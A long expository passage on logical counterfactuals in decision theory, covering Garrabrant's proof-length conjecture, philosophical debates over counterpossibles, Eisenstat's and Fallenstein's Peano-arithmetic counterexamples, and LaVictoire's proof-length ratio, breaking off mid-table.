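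His other example is Newcomb's problem, where "the box is empty" legitimately follows from "I take both boxes", even for people who would never take both. In the program version, the conditional "if A() = 2 then big = 0" follows from one line of U(). A proof in PA that refutes "A() = 2" has to trace the agent's whole deliberation, so the condition holds if the deliberation is long.

However, if A() consists of the single instruction "return 1", the refutation is about as short as the proof of the conditional, even though the box would also be empty if this simpler agent took both boxes.

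### Genuine consequences with no gap in length

The simple agent is not a counterexample, because Garrabrant offered a sufficient condition and said explicitly that it was not a definition. The conjecture is that ψ is a genuine consequence of φ if φ → ψ has a much shorter proof than ¬φ. It implies nothing about cases where the proof is not much shorter.

The converse is that every genuine consequence has such a short proof. A commenter on the conjecture argued that this "seems really false", using the false equation 52 × 63 = 3126 (the correct product is 3276). If that equation were true, 51 × 63 ought to be 63 less, or 3063, which is a sensible answer. But refuting the equation by doing the multiplication takes about as much work as splitting 52 × 63 into 51 × 63 + 63 and subtracting. The proof of the consequence is therefore not much shorter than the refutation, so comparing their lengths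 doesn't identify the consequence as genuine.

The commenter compared this with the claim that some map needs at least five colours if neighbouring regions are to differ. The four-colour theorem rules out such a map, but its known proofs are extremely long and rely on computers. The false multiplication doesn't seem to imply that such a map exists. PA nevertheless proves the conditional quickly, by refuting the multiplication and applying explosion, and it proves the opposite conditional in the same way. So the sensible consequence and the absurd one both have short proofs, and length does little to distinguish the proof that uses the supposition from the one that refutes it.

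This limits how an agent can use the conjecture, even if it is true. An agent needs an answer for every action it considers, including those it could quickly prove it will not take. The commenter wondered whether the preference for proofs that avoid contradiction was merely aesthetic, and suggested that "legitimate" might amount to a practical claim about a decision-making algorithm. On that reading, a consequence is legitimate if an agent does well by relying on it. This would give the term a clearer meaning, but it would be circular for the agent to then use legitimacy to work out which action does well.

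### Whether all counterpossibles are true

Philosophers have a more basic disagreement about "legitimate". Soares and Fallenstein brought the word "counterpossibles" into decision theory. On the standard account of counterfactuals, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in the closest possible worlds where its antecedent holds. A counterpossible has an impossible antecedent, so there are no such worlds. Nothing can then make it false, so it is true whatever its consequent is, and an agent has nothing to discover about it. *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals* quotes Lewis's remark that one may respond to an impossible supposition with a shrug: "If that were so, anything you like would be true!"

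If Lewis is right, every ψ is a legitimate consequence of every false mathematical statement, including any ψ with a short proof. Garrabrant's conjecture is then true but uninformative. Anyone who thinks the conjecture is informative has to believe that some counterpossibles are false.

There are arguments for the standard view that don't start from possible worlds. One of them goes like this, for an impossible φ and any β:

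1. "φ" and "φ and β" are both impossible, so they are necessarily equivalent.
2. If φ and β were both true, then β would be true.
3. Necessarily equivalent suppositions have the same consequences.
4. So if φ were true, β would be true.

The conjecture's supporters have to reject step 3. They can do so by letting one supposition replace another only when their equivalence has a short proof. When PA refutes φ, it also proves that φ is equivalent to "φ and β", but any proof of this equivalence yields a proof of φ → β in a few more steps. The equivalence can therefore have a short proof only if φ → β has one too. So if the refutation of φ is long, the argument gives no reason to accept an arbitrary β. The drawback is that two equivalent ways of stating a supposition may lead to different answers when the proof of their equivalence is long.

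Opponents of the standard view, often called vacuism, point to mathematicians' practice. Computability theory contains claims such as "if there were an algorithm for deciding which formulas of first-order logic are valid, there would be one for deciding which programs halt." Neither algorithm exists, but the claim is informative because it means that a solution to the first problem would yield a solution to the second. If we replace "which programs halt" with "which sentences of arithmetic are true", the claim appears to be false, because that task is harder still.

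These examples support the idea that mathematicians distinguish between counterpossibles, but they give less support to the idea that proof length explains the distinction. The usual proof that validity is undecidable shows that an algorithm for deciding validity would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. The proof of the true conditional is therefore a substantial part of the refutation of its premise. It may not be much shorter than the whole refutation, in which case the conjecture doesn't apply to one of its supporters' best examples.

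*Against Vacuism* extends this kind of case from science to mathematics. In ordinary counterfactual reasoning, people give up background assumptions that conflict with the supposition. Someone who asks what would have happened if the glass had not fallen, for example, stops assuming that it is in pieces. The paper attributes vacuism to a failure to do the same when the supposition is impossible. By this standard, limiting proof length is an indirect substitute for giving up assumptions. An agent that follows the conjecture keeps all its axioms, including those that contradict φ, and ignores proofs long enough to reach the contradiction.

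*Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals* takes a middle position on suppositions that break the laws of logic. On this view, conditionals with such suppositions can be false, but only if the supposition changes the meaning of words such as "not" and "or" in the consequent. This may well describe how people talk about rival logics, but it is of little use to an agent choosing between two boxes. The agent wants to know how much money it would get, not what "U() = 1000" would mean in a different language.

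The dispute also affects how philosophers understand necessity. Timothy Williamson has proposed defining necessity through counterfactuals: a statement is necessary if its falsehood would lead to a contradiction. He also holds that people judge a counterfactual by supposing its antecedent and assessing its consequent. Torza (2026), in *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?*, argues that the two ideas together, understood as Williamson intends, make our judgements of necessity and possibility trivial. If Torza is right, a vacuist cannot easily set aside how people actually reason from impossible suppositions. But this would not show that proof length captures that reasoning.

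### Adding to the supposition

Nobody could define a legitimate consequence, so another way to assess the conjecture was to check whether its results obey the right general laws. A participant at the same workshop suggested using Judea Pearl's axioms for causal counterfactuals as those laws. Two older tests come from the philosophy of language and use laws that hold for the material conditional but fail for ordinary counterfactuals.

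Under the first law, strengthening the antecedent, a supposition keeps its consequences when more is added to it. Counterfactuals don't obey this law. If someone had struck this match, it would have lit, but it doesn't follow that it would have lit if they had soaked it in water first. But if PA proves φ → ψ, it also proves (φ and χ) → ψ for every χ, and the proof is hardly any longer apart from the length of χ itself. A theory that equated counterfactual consequence with provable implication would therefore always allow this fallacious inference.

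Garrabrant's condition can block this inference, because adding χ may make the supposition much easier to refute. Take Newcomb's problem with an agent that deliberates for a long time before taking one box, and suppose the proofs have these invented lengths. PA proves "if A() = 2 then U() = 1000" in 200 symbols and needs 50,000 to refute "A() = 2", so this conditional meets the condition. Now add the supposition that the big box is full. The conditional "if A() = 2 and the big box is full, then U() = 1000" still has a proof of a little over 200 symbols. But the code of U() makes the box empty whenever A() = 2, so refuting the combined supposition also takes only about 200 symbols, and the conjecture no longer supports the conclusion that U() = 1000. This is the right result, since an agent that took both boxes and found the big one full would get $1,001,000. However, the conjecture doesn't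 support that answer either, because the supposition is still too easy to refute.

In general, refuting "φ and χ" amounts to proving φ → ¬χ, give or take a few steps, so adding χ is safe as long as φ → ¬χ has no short proof. This closely resembles a weaker law that does hold on the standard account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* explains how such laws correspond to constraints on the ordering of possible worlds by closeness. When any two worlds can be compared for closeness, the law is that if ψ would be true if φ were, and φ would not rule out χ, then ψ would also be true if φ and χ both were. It holds because some of the closest φ-worlds are then χ-worlds, and those are the closest worlds where both hold. The conjecture replaces "φ would not rule out χ" with "no short proof shows that φ rules out χ".

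### Chaining consequences together

The second law is transitivity, which would let us infer "if φ, then χ" from "if φ, then ψ" and "if ψ, then χ". *On the proof theoretic structure of counterfactual inference* (2025) gives the standard example of a loyal American during the Cold War. If he had been born a Russian, he would have been a Communist. If he had been a Communist, he would have been a traitor. But it does not follow that if he had been born a Russian, he would have been a traitor, because the second statement relies on his being American and the first supposes that he is not.

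Provable implication is transitive, and joining the two proofs adds only a few steps. To see what the length condition does, pretend that the facts about this man are theorems and that their shortest proofs have these lengths:

| Statement | Symbols in shortest proof |
|---|---|
| If he was born a Russian, he was a Communist | 100 |
| If he was a Communist, he was a traitor | 10,200 |
| He was not born a Russian | 10,000 |
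| He was not a Communist | 1,000,000 |

Each conditional has a proof much shorter than the refutation of its premise. The second proof takes 10,200 symbols because it has to show that he was not born a Russian. Joining the two proofs gives a proof of "if he was born a Russian, he was a traitor" that is about 10,300 symbols long, which is longer than the refutation of its premise. Unless there is a more direct proof, this conditional does not meet the length condition, and the bad inference fails.

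The length condition thus blocks transitivity when the second link relies on a fact that the original supposition φ denies and that is hard to prove. If that fact were easy to prove, φ would be easy to refute, and the first link would no longer meet the condition. The condition still allows transitivity, as one would want, when the proofs of both links together are much shorter than the refutation of φ.

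It also blocks some good chains. Suppose refuting φ takes 10,000 symbols and each of two links takes 4,000. Each link is less than half as long as the refutation, but together they take 8,000 symbols, which is more than half, even if neither relies on anything that φ calls into question. Similarly, when an agent combines several consequences of φ into one long statement, each part may have a short enough proof when the whole does not. So the statements that meet the condition may not describe a world, because in a world whatever follows from true statements is also true.

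### Replacing verdicts with probabilities

A follow-up to the conjecture, *An approach to logical counterfactuals inspired by the Demski prior*, tries to soften these boundaries by assigning each sentence a probability. The less a sentence is related to φ, the closer its probability can be to its actual truth value. If every sentence had to be either true or false in a counterfactual world, the boundary between what changes and what stays the same would be sharp, and in some worlds two sentences would be true but their conjunction false.

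The procedure starts with a theory that contains only φ, with no axioms of arithmetic. It then draws sentences at random, giving a sentence of ℓ bits weight 2^(−ℓ), so short sentences tend to come up early. It adds each drawn sentence that is true of the natural numbers and consistent with the theory so far. The probability of ψ given φ is the probability that the theory eventually implies ψ. For every sentence, the theory eventually implies either it or its negation, so each run produces a complete and consistent description of a world, and the probabilities obey the usual laws.

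The supposition that 91 is prime can be written as "whenever x × y = 91, x or y is 1". The true sentences "7 ≠ 1", "13 ≠ 1" and "7 × 13 = 91" cannot all be added to it. Any two of them can, so if nothing else has determined which one to reject, the procedure rejects whichever it draws last, most likely "7 × 13 = 91" because it is the longest. In most of these runs, then, 7 × 13 is not 91, and 7 and 13 are still different from 1. *Against Vacuism* recommends giving up assumptions in this way.

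The link to proof length is informal. If φ → ψ has a simple proof and ψ is a complicated sentence, the procedure will probably accept the few simple truths that the proof needs before it draws ψ. The theory then implies ψ, so ψ gets a high probability. A simple proof of φ → ψ gives no reason to expect φ to be probable given ψ, which is the right result because a consequence need not imply its supposition.

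The proposal might keep the advantages of proof length without depending on a proof system, since a set of sentences that is consistent in one system is consistent in all equivalent ones. But the procedure depends on the number of bits needed to write each sentence, which can change with the notation. No program can even approximate the procedure's probabilities, because it uses the set of all arithmetical truths, though replacing that set with PA makes an approximation possible. The proposal also presents its expectation that simple proofs lead to high probabilities as an intuition that could be very wrong.

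## The counterexamples: agents that reason about their own consistency

Eisenstat first described his counterexample in a comment under Garrabrant's conjecture and then gave a simpler version in *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*. He made an agent's payoff depend on whether PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove.

### A payoff that depends on the consistency of PA

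The simpler version uses these two programs:

```
U():
    if A() = 1:
        if PA is consistent:  return 10
        otherwise:            return 0
    otherwise:  return 5

A():
    if PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 10":  return 1
    otherwise:  return 2
```

Action 2 always yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and nothing if it isn't, and the agent takes it only if PA proves that it yields 10. Eisenstat notes that this agent reasons much like modal UDT. It can be shorter because action 2 obviously yields 5, so the agent only needs to check for a proof that action 1 yields 10. Running either program would take a halting oracle, but the conditions they check are sentences of arithmetic, so PA can prove things about them.

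A() returns 2 and U() returns 5. To see why, suppose PA proved "if A() = 1 then U() = 10". The agent would find the proof and return 1. PA could verify this, so it would also prove that U() = 10. But U() returns 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA would have proved its own consistency, which no consistent theory of this kind can do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

"A() = 1" is therefore a false mathematical statement, and we can ask what U() would have returned if it had been true. The natural answer is 10, because PA is consistent and U() returns 10 for action 1 in that case. Eisenstat allows that someone might be less sure and give some probability to 0 as well, but the conjecture implies that the answer is definitely 0.

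### How PA proves the wrong answer

Let S be the sentence "A() = 1 and U() is not 0". Eisenstat adds S to PA as an extra axiom and shows that the resulting theory, PA + S, proves its own consistency. The first seven steps are carried out inside PA + S:

1. A() = 1 and U() is not 0. This is the new axiom.
2. PA is consistent. Otherwise U() would return 0 for action 1.
3. PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 10". The agent's code returns 1 only if there is such a proof.
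4. PA proves "A() = 1". Given the proof in step 3, PA can check that the agent's search succeeds and that the agent returns 1.
5. PA proves "U() = 10", by combining steps 3 and 4.
6. PA does not prove "if A() = 1 then U() = 0". If it did, step 4 would give a proof of "U() = 0", which contradicts step 5, and PA is consistent by step 2.
7. "If A() = 1 then U() = 0" is the negation of S. So PA does not refute S, which means that PA + S is consistent.

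The last two steps are about PA + S, seen from outside:

8. PA + S proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent.
9. PA therefore refutes S, which means that PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 0".

Step 8 applies Gödel's theorem to PA + S, not to PA itself. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives a version general enough to cover PA + S. It applies to every consistent theory that extends a weak arithmetic called Q, has axioms a computer can list, and can prove a certain lemma about its own proofs. Q is too weak to prove the lemma, but PA is strong enough and remains so when a single axiom is added. Eisenstat adds that Löb's theorem would work just as well.

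Informally, if the agent took action 1, it must have found a proof that action 1 yields 10. PA would then prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do. So PA would be inconsistent, and U() would return 0.

### Why PA cannot rule out action 1

The conjecture applies only if "A() = 1" has no short refutation, and PA has no refutation of it at all. If PA proved that A() is not 1, then by explosion it would also prove "if A() = 1 then U() = 10". The agent would find that proof and return 1, and PA would prove that it does, contradicting itself. The agent has no explicit chicken rule, but its proof search has the same effect for action 1.

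Eisenstat argues for a slightly stronger claim using models. A model of PA is a structure in which all of PA's axioms are true. The natural numbers are one model, but others contain extra elements larger than every natural number. Since PA does not prove Con(PA), there is a model in which "PA is inconsistent" is true. In that model, one of the extra elements counts as the code of a proof of a contradiction, though it does not correspond to any proof someone could write down.

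An inconsistent theory proves everything, so in this model PA also "proves" the sentence the agent is looking for. A() therefore returns 1, and U() returns 0. Whatever PA really proves is true in all its models, so PA cannot prove that A() is not 1, or even "if A() = 1 then U() is not 0".

PA thus proves that A() returns 1 if and only if PA is inconsistent. As Eisenstat points out, the conjecture then also implies that PA would be inconsistent if the agent took action 1. This seems at least as wrong as the payoff of 0, because a short program's choice between two numbers shouldn't affect whether the axioms of arithmetic contradict each other.

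### A version in which both answers have proofs

One might object that the conjecture compares the lengths of two shortest proofs, and here one of the two proofs doesn't exist. Eisenstat anticipated this objection in his original comment. He thought it natural to count the length as infinite when there is no proof, and expected that a more tedious example could avoid the problem altogether. His later post provides one by limiting the agent's search:

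```
A():
    if PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 10" in at most n symbols:  return 1
    otherwise:  return 2
```

U() stays the same. PA now proves both conditionals and also proves that A() is not 1, so every length in the comparison is finite:

| Sentence | Length of shortest proof in PA |
|---|---|
| If A() = 1, then U() = 0 | At most proportional to log n |
| If A() = 1, then U() = 10 | More than n |
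| A() is not 1 | More than n, apart from a small constant |

The misleading proof is the same as before, except that it now has to include n, which takes about log n symbols to write. The proof only has to show what would follow if the search succeeded, without going through the search itself, however long that might take.

The intuitive answer can't have a proof of n symbols or fewer. If it had one, the agent would find it and return 1, and PA would again prove its own consistency. So the search fails, and A() returns 2. PA can prove this by checking that no string of at most n symbols is a suitable proof. Explosion then gives "if A() = 1 then U() = 10". Any other refutation of "A() = 1" would yield this conditional in the same way, so no refutation can be much shorter than n symbols.

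Raising n from a million to a trillion adds only 20 binary digits wherever the misleading proof mentions n. The shortest proof of the intuitive answer grows from more than a million symbols to more than a trillion. For large n, the example easily meets Garrabrant's provisional standard of half the length.

The conjecture fails even if it requires a bigger gap between the proof lengths. The agent's code can contain a short program that computes an enormous n, such as a tower of exponentials, instead of listing n's digits. The misleading proof doesn't need to calculate n, so it stays short. For any computable standard of "much shorter", some n is large enough to meet it.

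### Whether a stronger system would give the right answer

The bounded version does not address Garrabrant's worry about counterexamples that depend on a quick proof in a stronger system. Both of Eisenstat's versions are close to being such counterexamples. With Con(PA) as an extra axiom, "if A() = 1 then U() = 10" follows from a line or two of U(), and most people surely expect 10 because they believe PA is consistent.

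Eisenstat remarked in his comment that the example also works for other theories that extend PA, as long as the theory in U() includes the agent's. If an agent adds Con(PA) to its axioms, U() can depend on whether the enlarged theory is consistent, and the same derivation still works. Someone evaluating the agent from outside can always use a theory one step stronger than the one in the programs. The agent can't do this, because U() can depend on the consistency of whatever theory the agent uses.

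The counterexample is a stronger objection to the conjecture as a guide for an agent's own reasoning than as a tool for an outside observer, who is free to add axioms. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* takes the observer's perspective and evaluates the same programs with consistency added as an axiom.

### Fallenstein's question about soundness

Eisenstat's original comment used a full modal UDT agent with an explicit chicken rule. The payoffs were the same, 10 or 0 for the risky action and 5 for the safe one. In a part of the argument carried out inside PA, Eisenstat assumed that PA is consistent and concluded that PA cannot prove that the agent rejects the safe action, because the chicken rule would then make the agent take it.

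Fallenstein replied that this step seemed to need soundness, not just consistency. If PA proves that the agent won't take the safe action and the agent then takes it, PA has proved something false, but a consistent theory can do that. For example, if PA is consistent, so is PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" added. The argument had assumed only that PA is consistent, so showing that PA proved something false would not contradict that assumption.

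Eisenstat answered that the contradiction appears once PA takes the chicken rule into account:

1. Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take the safe action.
2. PA can then check this proof, so it also proves that such a proof exists.
3. From the agent's code, PA proves that the chicken rule makes the agent take the safe action.
4. PA has now proved both that the agent takes the safe action and that it doesn't, so PA is inconsistent.

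So consistency is enough after all. Eisenstat agreed that he had skipped too much, and noticed that the argument also needed this step to show that the agent gets past the chicken rule and starts comparing payoffs. The question doesn't arise for the simplified programs, because the agent in them has only one sentence to look for.

### Fallenstein's example

Fallenstein also had an example of her own, from earlier work on the odd effects of the chicken rule. In it, the payoff depends on whether PA can prove that the agent will not take an action:

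```
U():
    if A() = 1:
        if PA proves "A() is not 1":  return 0
        otherwise:                    return 10
    otherwise:  return 5
```

Action 1 looks like the better choice. A program that just returns 1 gets 10, because PA, if consistent, doesn't prove that this program returns something else. Fallenstein's agent is modal UDT, which goes through the payoffs from best to worst and here checks action 1 before action 2 for each payoff. A proof that A() is not 1 would therefore make it take action 1, as an explicit chicken rule would.

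This agent nevertheless takes action 2 and gets 5. Let C be the sentence "if A() = 1, then PA proves that A() is not 1".

1. Suppose PA proves C. From the code of U(), PA then also proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 0".
2. Suppose also that A() = 1. PA easily proves that action 2 yields 5, so the agent's search stops there at the latest. The agent can have returned 1 only because PA proves that action 1 yields 10 or that it yields 5.
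3. PA has now proved two different payoffs for action 1. U() can return only one number, so PA proves that A() is not 1.
4. So if PA proves C, then C is true. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem PA proves C.

It follows that PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 0". If PA is consistent, it does not prove that A() is not 1, since such a proof would make the agent return 1. Under the conjecture, U() = 0 is therefore a genuine consequence of action 1, as in Eisenstat's example, but the intuitive answer is again 10.

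In Fallenstein's explanation, an agent like this effectively uses the models of PA as its possible worlds. It expects an action to yield u if U() returns u in every model where the agent takes that action. The chicken rule guarantees at least one such model for each action. But if the agent actually rejects an action, the models where it takes that action are ones in which "PA proves that the agent does not take this action" is true, since otherwise the agent would have no reason to take it. U() imposes its penalty in exactly these models, so action 1 goes badly in every world the agent considers.

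Fallenstein thinks her example is more than a case of an agent doing badly, because the counterfactual itself seems to be wrong. One could object that every agent does badly in some situations, and she accepts this. For any program, there is a universe that penalises agents for doing what that program does and rewards them for doing anything else. But the counterfactual in such a universe seems correct. The program would still have been penalised if its output had been different, because the universe would have compared that output with itself.

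Fallenstein also contrasts her example with a universe that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it isn't. PA can't prove what either action leads to, so the agent falls back on its default action and may well choose badly. The missing proofs at least show that the agent lacks information. In Fallenstein's example, PA proves exactly one payoff for each action, so there is no such warning. Her proof applies to an agent that uses PA, but one could design a similar problem for an agent with a stronger theory.

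### Reasoning from an action back to its cause

A clash with intuition might not seem enough to reject the conjecture, because people have little experience of imagining that a program returns something it does not, and their intuitions about this could be mistaken. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* therefore looks for a fault in the proof itself and finds it in step 3 of the derivation.

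That step infers "the agent's search succeeded" from "A() = 1". The inference is logically valid because the agent returns 1 only if its search succeeds. But the search determines the action, so the step reasons backwards from an effect to its cause. Someone who asks what would happen if the agent took action 1 is asking about the action's effects rather than its causes.

The same distinction matters with a barometer. If its needle drops by itself, a storm is probably coming, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring a storm. Statisticians can represent the difference with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. To calculate what an intervention would do, they use graph surgery, which removes the arrows leading into the variable they are changing. The change can then affect only the variables downstream.

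In Eisenstat's example, one arrow would run from the proof search to A(), and another from A() to U(). The consistency of PA would affect both the search and U(). Cutting the arrow into A() and setting A() to 1 leaves everything upstream unchanged, so the search still fails, PA is still consistent, and U() returns 10.

Eisenstat warns that there is no good logical counterpart to this method yet. PA's axioms don't specify which facts cause which. Given the code of A(), PA can infer the action from the outcome of the search or the outcome from the action, and both proofs are short. The length of a proof therefore doesn't show whether it goes from cause to effect or from effect to cause.

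*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* traces this kind of failure to what it calls the inferential theory, which says that an agent should treat a possible action like new information and see what follows from it. In logic, this means adding "A() = 1" to the axioms. If PA proves that an action leads to a bad result, an agent that adds the action as an axiom can always infer the bad result, even if the proof relied on reasoning backwards. The post concludes that almost any version of the theory fails in Troll Bridge, which has the same structure as Eisenstat's example.

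But banning all backward reasoning would go too far. Two different programs might each cooperate if PA proves a certain theorem and defect otherwise. If the first cooperates, the second should too, and a theory of logical counterfactuals is supposed to capture connections like this. The obvious way to infer it is to reason back from the first program's output to the theorem, then forward to the second program's output. A commenter in the later discussion of proof length similarly said that handling related algorithms seems to require reasoning a short way back into the mathematical facts behind an action.

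The diagnosis identifies the faulty step in Eisenstat's proof, but it doesn't give a general test for which backward steps to allow. We would want the supposition to change whether the theorem has a proof in the example of the two programs, but to leave the consistency of PA fixed in Eisenstat's example. Both are facts about proofs, and PA's rules of inference don't distinguish between them.

### What would follow, given what PA can prove

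The participants in the May workshop had discussed whether a counterfactual should be relative to a state of knowledge. This suggests a defence of the conjecture. People know that PA is consistent whatever the agent does, so action 1 would yield 10 relative to their knowledge. Someone who knows only what PA proves does not know that PA is consistent, and action 1 might yield 0 relative to that person's knowledge. The conjecture would then be correct relative to this more limited knowledge.

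Eisenstat raised this defence in his original comment, but had two doubts about it. The first was that the original proof relied on an obscure step, a fixed-point theorem from provability logic, so he couldn't tell whether it amounted to reasonable counterfactual thinking. His simplified proof avoids that step but reveals the backward inference from the action to the search, which makes the defence less appealing.

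His second doubt is harder to answer. If PA merely lacked information, one would expect the question to stay open, just as a person who doesn't know whether a coin landed heads shouldn't be certain that it landed tails. Yet under the conjecture, PA's inability to prove its own consistency leads to a definite claim that PA would be inconsistent if the agent took action 1. Limited knowledge can explain why PA fails to prove that action 1 yields 10, but not why it would be right to conclude that action 1 yields 0.

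The difference is easy to overlook because the agent's choice is defensible. The agent acts only on proofs and can't prove that action 1 is safe, so taking the 5 makes sense. The simplified agent doesn't even use the misleading conditional, since it takes action 2 as soon as its search for the other one fails. The example counts against the conjecture because of what it implies about the action not taken, even if the agent should take the 5.

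### Whether the agent controls the consistency of PA

Another commenter suggested that one could take the proof at face value. The agent might consistently reason that if it freely chose the risky action, it would make PA inconsistent and so get nothing. The commenter mostly rejected this reading but thought it gave the counterfactual a little support.

The suggestion is less strange in decision theory than elsewhere. In the program version of Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice determines what an earlier prediction was, even though that prediction is already a mathematical fact when the agent acts. Someone who accepts this might wonder why the choice couldn't also determine another mathematical fact, such as whether PA is consistent.

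The two cases differ in how the fact is connected to the agent. The predictor runs A(), so its prediction and the agent's choice are outputs of the same program. Whether PA is consistent depends on what follows from its axioms, which don't refer to A(). PA proves that A() returns 1 exactly when PA is inconsistent, but an equivalence doesn't show which side depends on the other. In the code, what the agent does depends on what PA proves.

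Replacing the agent with a program that simply returns 1 supports the same conclusion. U() then returns 10, so action 1 can occur without making arithmetic inconsistent. A defender can fairly reply that this is a different program, and that the original question was what would follow if A() itself returned 1. But the defender still has to hold that the same action with the same payoff rule would make PA inconsistent when one program takes it but not when another does.

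The suggestion accurately describes what an observer should infer. In a later discussion of Troll Bridge, one commenter pointed out that someone who knows the agent's code and sees it start to cross should conclude that its reasoning is inconsistent and expect the bad outcome. Likewise, anyone who saw Eisenstat's agent return 1 would have excellent evidence that PA is inconsistent and should expect U() to return 0. But while the agent is still deciding, it has no such observation to explain and needs to know what its action would bring about.

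## Comparing the proof of a statement with the proof of its negation

The next attempt adds the supposition to the axioms, even though the axioms may then contradict each other. LaVictoire developed it in conversation with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell at a later MIRI workshop. MIRI (2015) listed his post about it, *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, as new on 3 October, five months after Garrabrant made the first conjecture. The post compares the length of the shortest proof of a statement with that of the shortest proof of its negation and turns the comparison into a number between 0 and 1.

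### The proof-length ratio

For a set of axioms S and a statement φ, LaVictoire defines

ν_S(φ) = d_S(¬φ) / (d_S(¬φ) + d_S(φ))

where d_S is proof length from S, as before. He reads the result as a kind of probability that φ would hold if S did. It is close to 1 when φ is much easier to prove than ¬φ, close to 0 when φ is much harder to prove, and 1/2 when the two proofs are equally long. The ratios for φ and ¬φ always add up to 1.

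If S is consistent, it can't prove both φ and ¬φ, so at least one of the two lengths is infinite. The ratio is 1 if S proves φ and 0 if S refutes it. If S does neither, both lengths are infinite and the ratio is undefined. LaVictoire suggests that one could search for proofs up to some maximum length and let the maximum grow, which would give 1/2. So for consistent axioms, the ratio depends only on whether S proves φ, refutes it, or does neither.

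The ratio becomes more useful when S is inconsistent, for example when S consists of PA and a false statement φ that PA can refute, such as "A() = 2" for an agent that returns 1. By explosion, S proves every statement and its negation, so every length is finite and the ratio always has a value. A proof of ψ from PA with φ as an extra axiom is about as long as a proof of "if φ then ψ" from PA alone. So the ratio in effect compares the proof lengths of "if φ then ψ" and "if φ then not ψ", as Garrabrant's conjecture does, but expresses the result as a degree of support.

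### Axioms that contradict each other after 1,000 symbols

Suppose the shortest proof of a contradiction from S has 1,000 symbols, and φ has a proof of 100 symbols. The shortest proof of ¬φ has at least about 900 symbols, because joining it to the proof of φ gives a contradiction. It has at most slightly more than 1,000, because ¬φ follows from the contradiction by explosion. The length of the proof of ¬φ divided by the combined length of both proofs is therefore between 900/1,000 and 1,000/1,100, or about 0.9.

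Some statements have nothing to do with the contradiction, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture has no direct proof or refutation shorter than 1,000 symbols, the shortest proof of either the conjecture or its negation derives the contradiction and applies explosion. Both proofs take about 1,000 symbols, so the ratio is about 1/2.

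Other lengths give these values, if we ignore the few symbols needed to apply explosion:

| Shortest proof of φ | Shortest proof of ¬φ | Ratio for φ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 to 1,000 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 900 to 1,000 | 0.90 to 0.91 |
| 500 | 500 to 1,000 | 0.50 to 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 |

Garrabrant had provisionally taken "much shorter" to mean "half as long". By LaVictoire's measure, a proof half as long as the contradiction provides little support and possibly none. The measure reaches 0.9 only if the proof is at most about a ninth as long as the contradiction.

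The last row also covers established theorems. If PA's shortest proof of a theorem has 5,000 symbols, the theorem and its negation both have shorter proofs from the contradiction. The ratio is then 1/2, even though PA proves the theorem without the false axiom. In the impossible world that S describes, a statement is settled only if it has a proof or disproof shorter than those that use the contradiction.

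### Fermat's Last Theorem, 1 + 1 = 3 and naive set theory

The ratio never reaches 0 or 1 when S is inconsistent. Let N be the length of the shortest contradiction. LaVictoire assumes that applying explosion adds one unit of length, so no statement needs a proof longer than N + 1. No proof is shorter than 1. The most favourable case for φ would be a proof of length 1 and a refutation of length N + 1, and the least favourable would be the reverse. This gives

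1/(N + 2) ≤ ν_S(φ) ≤ (N + 1)/(N + 2)

For N = 1,000, the limits are about 0.001 and 0.999. If length is counted in symbols, the last step adds a little more than one unit because it includes φ written out in full, but the limits are still close to these values when φ is short.

LaVictoire thinks the limits may be an advantage, because they fit how far mathematicians can reason from different falsehoods. Fermat's Last Theorem states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If its shortest proof is as long as the known ones suggest, adding its negation to the axioms leads to a contradiction only after an enormous number of symbols. A mathematician could say with some confidence what else would be true if the theorem were false. For example, there would have to be a solution in which n is 4 or an odd prime, because every whole number above 2 is a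 multiple of one of these. This consequence takes a few lines to prove from the negation, so its ratio is close to 1, as is the ratio of "2 + 2 = 4".

It is much harder to say what mathematics would be like if 1 + 1 were 3, because PA has a very short refutation of that statement. If deriving the contradiction takes 50 symbols, a statement with a 25-symbol proof has a ratio of at most about 2/3. Any statement that would normally take more than 50 symbols to prove or refute, which might include routine multiplications, then has a ratio of about 1/2.

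Naive set theory doesn't fit this pattern. Russell's paradox takes only a few lines to derive, so by LaVictoire's measure the theory should have been about as uninformative as arithmetic with 1 + 1 = 3, but it was more informative than that. The ratio depends on the shortest proof of a contradiction, even if nobody has found it, whereas the mathematicians who used the theory had only the proofs they had found.

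### When the values add up like probabilities

Probabilities are additive. The chance of rain is the chance of rain with wind plus the chance of rain without wind. For LaVictoire's ratio, the corresponding equation is

ν_S(φ and ψ) + ν_S(φ and not ψ) ≈ ν_S(φ)

He shows that it holds approximately if at least one of φ, ¬φ, ψ and ¬ψ has a proof of some length n that is much shorter than the contradiction. The error is then at most roughly proportional to n/N.

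To see why, let N = 1,000 again, and suppose ψ has a 10-symbol proof, φ has a 500-symbol proof, and ¬φ takes the full 1,000. The ratio for φ is 2/3. Proving "φ and ψ" takes at most 10 symbols more than proving φ, and refuting it takes at most 10 fewer than refuting φ, so its ratio is almost the same, about 0.66. "φ and not ψ" is easy to refute because ψ has such a short proof, but proving it takes at least 990 symbols, so its ratio is about 0.01. The two ratios should add up to the ratio for φ, and they do, at about 0.67.

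LaVictoire also describes a case that appears to break the equation. Let φ and θ be two statements whose proofs have nothing to do with each other or with the contradiction, and let ψ be "φ and θ". He sets the length of φ's proof at half that of the contradiction and θ's at a third. With a contradiction of 1,200 symbols, the lengths are roughly as follows:

| Statement | Its shortest proof | Shortest proof of its negation | Ratio |
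|---|---|---|---|
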